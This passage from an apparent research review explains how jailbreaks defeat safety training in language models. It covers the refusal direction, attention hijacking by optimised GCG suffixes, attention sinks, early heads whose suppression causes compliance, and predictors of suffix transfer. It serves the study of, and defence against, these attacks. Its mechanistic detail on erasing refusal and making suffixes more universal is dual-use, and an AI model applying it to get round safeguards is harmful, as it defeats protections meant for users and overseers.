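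r = (average vector on harmful instructions) − (average vector on harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate for r, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best. Its direction is the refusal direction, and the strength of a model's refusal signal is how far the model's vector extends in that direction. Erasing the vector's component in that direction throughout the model largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

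The same paper contains an early version of the hijacking idea. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, added it to 128 harmful instructions, and compared it with random text of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random text, but with the suffix it fell to roughly the level seen for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally add most to the signal usually attend to the harmful instruction, but when the suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix. The researchers described this as hijacking a year before Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif posted their preprint, but cautioned that they had studied only one suffix on one model.

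Arditi and colleagues had already observed that a suffix can divert attention from the request. Ben-Tov and his co-authors extended this observation to about 1,200 suffixes, measured contributions instead of attention weights, and linked the strength of the effect to universality.

Hijacking could be the step that weakens the refusal signal. A suffix could draw attention away from the instruction, and it could also oppose the signal directly. Suppose that an attention head gives the instruction a weight of 0.7 and neutral text the other 0.3, and that the instruction would add 10 to the signal at full weight. The head then adds 7. If a neutral suffix takes a weight of 0.6 and leaves the instruction with 0.2, the head adds only 2. If the suffix would instead add −3 at full weight, the total drops to 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × (−3) = 0.2.

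The dominance score cannot distinguish these cases because it measures contributions along the direction of the attention output, not along the refusal direction. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* does not establish which directions hijacking amplifies or what happens in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which follow attention in each layer. An MLP could weaken the refusal signal in response to a suffix's contribution even if that contribution had no component along the refusal direction.

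Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, apparently because the directions share a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. Measuring along one direction may therefore miss part of a model's tendency to refuse.

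### Safety training and the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They compared the original Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions on harmful answers to 330 instructions. Each model's two versions differed most in their predictions over the first few tokens and much less after that.

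The trained models opened about 96% of their answers with a stock refusal. When the researchers started the original models' answers with such a phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2–16% on Llama-2 and from 85% to 1–14% on Gemma, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Ordinary training does little to teach it more, because people rarely write example answers that start to help and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also produces no harmful openings for training to correct.

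Qi and colleagues locate most of the effect of safety training in the first few tokens of the answer, which explains why GCG can succeed by optimizing only for an opening that agrees to the request. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif locate the suffix's effect nearby, in the tokens just before the answer.

The two accounts do not match perfectly. Supplying the opening of the response usually failed to restore the jailbreaks in the blocking experiment, though it should have worked if only the opening mattered. The template tokens seem to carry some resistance that lasts beyond the first few words.

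*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the template tokens that open the model's turn held a much clearer signal of harmfulness than the words of the answer. Inserting these tokens again partway through a harmful answer exposed the signal, which grew clearer as the answer went on. This suggests that a suffix that dominates the template tokens acts where the model's assessment of the request is easiest to find.

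Developers may be able to make safety training deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with a standard method, on all three models tested. The gain extended well past the opening of the answer, and the models better resisted attacks that start the answer for them. An agreeing opening would help an attacker less against such a model, so a suffix might need a longer-lasting effect.

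### Attention sinks and specialised heads

Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning come closer to showing what a jailbreak does to the refusal signal. One, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, reports that weakening heavily attended suffix tokens made attacks fail more often. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In ordinary prompts, the first token and punctuation marks are often sinks too.

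The paper traces the change in attack success to the refusal direction. The suffix's sinks reduce the refusal signal, and the reductions add up across layers. In terms of the worked example, the suffix contributes a negative amount as well as taking attention away from the instruction. The result supports the hijacking account and suggests that it also applies to several suffix methods besides GCG, although a sink need not have a high dominance score.

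Yin and colleagues examined individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They began with about 10,000 attack attempts by several methods, including GCG, prompts packed with examples of compliance, and prompts written by another language model. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version, leaving 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

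About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, normally add to the refusal signal but did so much less under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack than to the plain request. Overall refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell by 44% on Llama-2 and 28% on Llama-3. These percentages include heads that push away from refusal as well as heads that push towards it, so not all of the remaining activity favors refusal.

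Yin and colleagues tested whether the early heads matter by suppressing them on plain harmful requests. Llama-3 and Llama-2 then complied with most of the requests. When the same number of random heads were suppressed instead, Llama-3 complied with only 4% of requests and Llama-2 with 10%. Yin and colleagues conclude that suppressing the early heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, but they do not claim that every real attack works this way.

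Yin and colleagues also split each head's output by token, much as the dominance score does, but measured each token's contribution along the refusal direction. The text added by the attack lowered the output of the early heads and raised that of the middle-layer heads, each by about 1.5 standard deviations. The words of the original request had similar effects on both groups. This kind of measurement would show which directions hijacking amplifies, but they pooled several attack types and did not isolate GCG.

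Their result can be reconciled with the finding of Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a suffix reduced the refusal signal to the level of a harmless request. They measured the total signal at the last token, which can be low while some of its components remain high. The two studies also used different models. Zhao and colleagues, whose 2025 work *Minionese* summarises, offer another way to reconcile the results. They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while leaving the recognition of harm in place.

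The layers where the two effects appear are harder to reconcile. Most of the suppressed heads are near the start of the model, whereas hijacking strength was most closely related to universality about three-quarters of the way through Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Suppressing the early heads might lead to the later hijacking, but showing this would require following the same suffixes through both stages.

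### What makes a suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied universality statistically. On each of four models, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others.

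For each combination, the researchers measured how much the suffix reduced the refusal signal, which they call the suffix push:

push = r · a(request) − r · a(request + suffix)

Here *a* is the model's vector at the end of the prompt. The suffix can also change *a* in ways that don't affect the refusal signal, and the orthogonal shift is the length of that part of the change. The third measurement was the request's refusal signal without any suffix.

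The table converts Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' estimates into odds ratios. Each figure shows how the odds of a successful jailbreak change when one property rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A figure of 2 means the odds double, and a figure of 0.5 means they halve.

| Model | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Request's own refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | × 21 | × 1.3 | × 0.28 |
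| Vicuna-13B | × 32 | × 0.46 | × 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B | × 37 | × 0.76 | × 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 2.9 | × 1.7 | × 0.84 (not significant) |

A larger push made success more likely on every model, and it was the strongest of the three predictors on all but Vicuna. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect that differed in sign between models. When considered alone, it was associated with higher success on all four, probably because suffixes that produce a larger push tend to change the vector in other ways too. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation, so suffixes don't transfer mainly by working on near-copies of the original request.

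These results fit the earlier suggestion that a suffix can dominate the last position without having much effect on refusal. Hijacking strength would then measure how much influence a suffix has, and the push would measure how much of that influence goes towards preventing a refusal. A direct test would measure both on the same suffixes and check whether hijacking strength still predicts universality after accounting for the push.

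Experiments that changed the search have not settled which property is more basic. Rewarding a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift modestly improved transfer on Llama-3.2-1B, and rewarding hijacking raised universality in Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's tests. Either reward could also have increased the other property.

### One mechanism or several?

All of this evidence is wholly or partly about optimised suffixes. Researchers disagree about how much the different types of jailbreak have in common, so it is unclear whether the evidence applies to jailbreaks in general.

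Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue for a shared mechanism. They collected 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, role-play and requests for a poem, and worked mainly with four easily jailbroken models (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B). For each effective type, they averaged the change it made to the model's vector at the end of the instruction. They then subtracted this average, the jailbreak vector, while the model processed successful jailbreaks of various types.

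Subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 100% to 14% or less, whichever jailbreak type and model the vector came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% of the jailbreaks working. If each type worked in its own way, one type's vector should have had little effect on the others. The researchers could build a GCG vector for three models, and on those models it stopped every jailbreak they tried.

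The result is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks. The jailbreak vectors mostly point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one makes the model treat a request as more harmful. That could restore a refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked, just as adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless questions about yoga.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery partly addressed this by removing the harmfulness component from the vectors. On Vicuna-13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still worked after this change, compared with 2% with the full vectors. On MPT-7B, the change made almost no difference. They conclude that suppressing the model's perception of harm is a central part of most jailbreaks but not the only part. The types of jailbreak that suppressed it most were not the most successful, which also suggests that something else matters.

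In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) inferred nearly the opposite, that different attacks exploit different features. They studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods on five open models, and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% on three of the models. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attack types out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, with Ministral-8B the main exception.

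A probe may also fail on a new attack, though, because it learned to recognise the wording of particular attacks that happened to work, which would be useless on an unfamiliar one. Some probes also had few successful attacks to learn from, because the median attack method worked on only 2% to 10% of requests on four of the five models.

The choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement, since both teams tested Llama-3.2-3B. On that model, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that subtracting jailbreak vectors cut success to between 9% and 18%, compared with 57% for a random vector, although they compared only three types of jailbreak. A more likely explanation is that the teams measured different things. Subtracting a vector tests whether jailbreaks can be undone in the same way, while a probe tests whether their success looks the same inside the model. Jailbreaks could start in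 different ways and still all end up weakening the refusal signal.

On that reading, hijacking is one way to reach a common result and need not occur in every jailbreak. Hand-written jailbreaks have lower dominance scores and probably rely on it less. A role-play prompt, for example, might change how the model interprets the request without any one part of the prompt dominating the last few positions. Loss of attention to the request may be more common than domination by a suffix. *Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes this loss as a general account of jailbreaks, covering role-play as well as suffixes. Its defence sharpens the model's attention so that more of it stays on the unsafe request.

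Even for GCG, the account may depend on where the optimised text is placed, because optimised prefixes can succeed without drawing much attention. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that position also affects how often an attack succeeds. Optimised suffixes also seem to work less well on larger models, although the 2026 evidence for this comes from searches with limited computing power.
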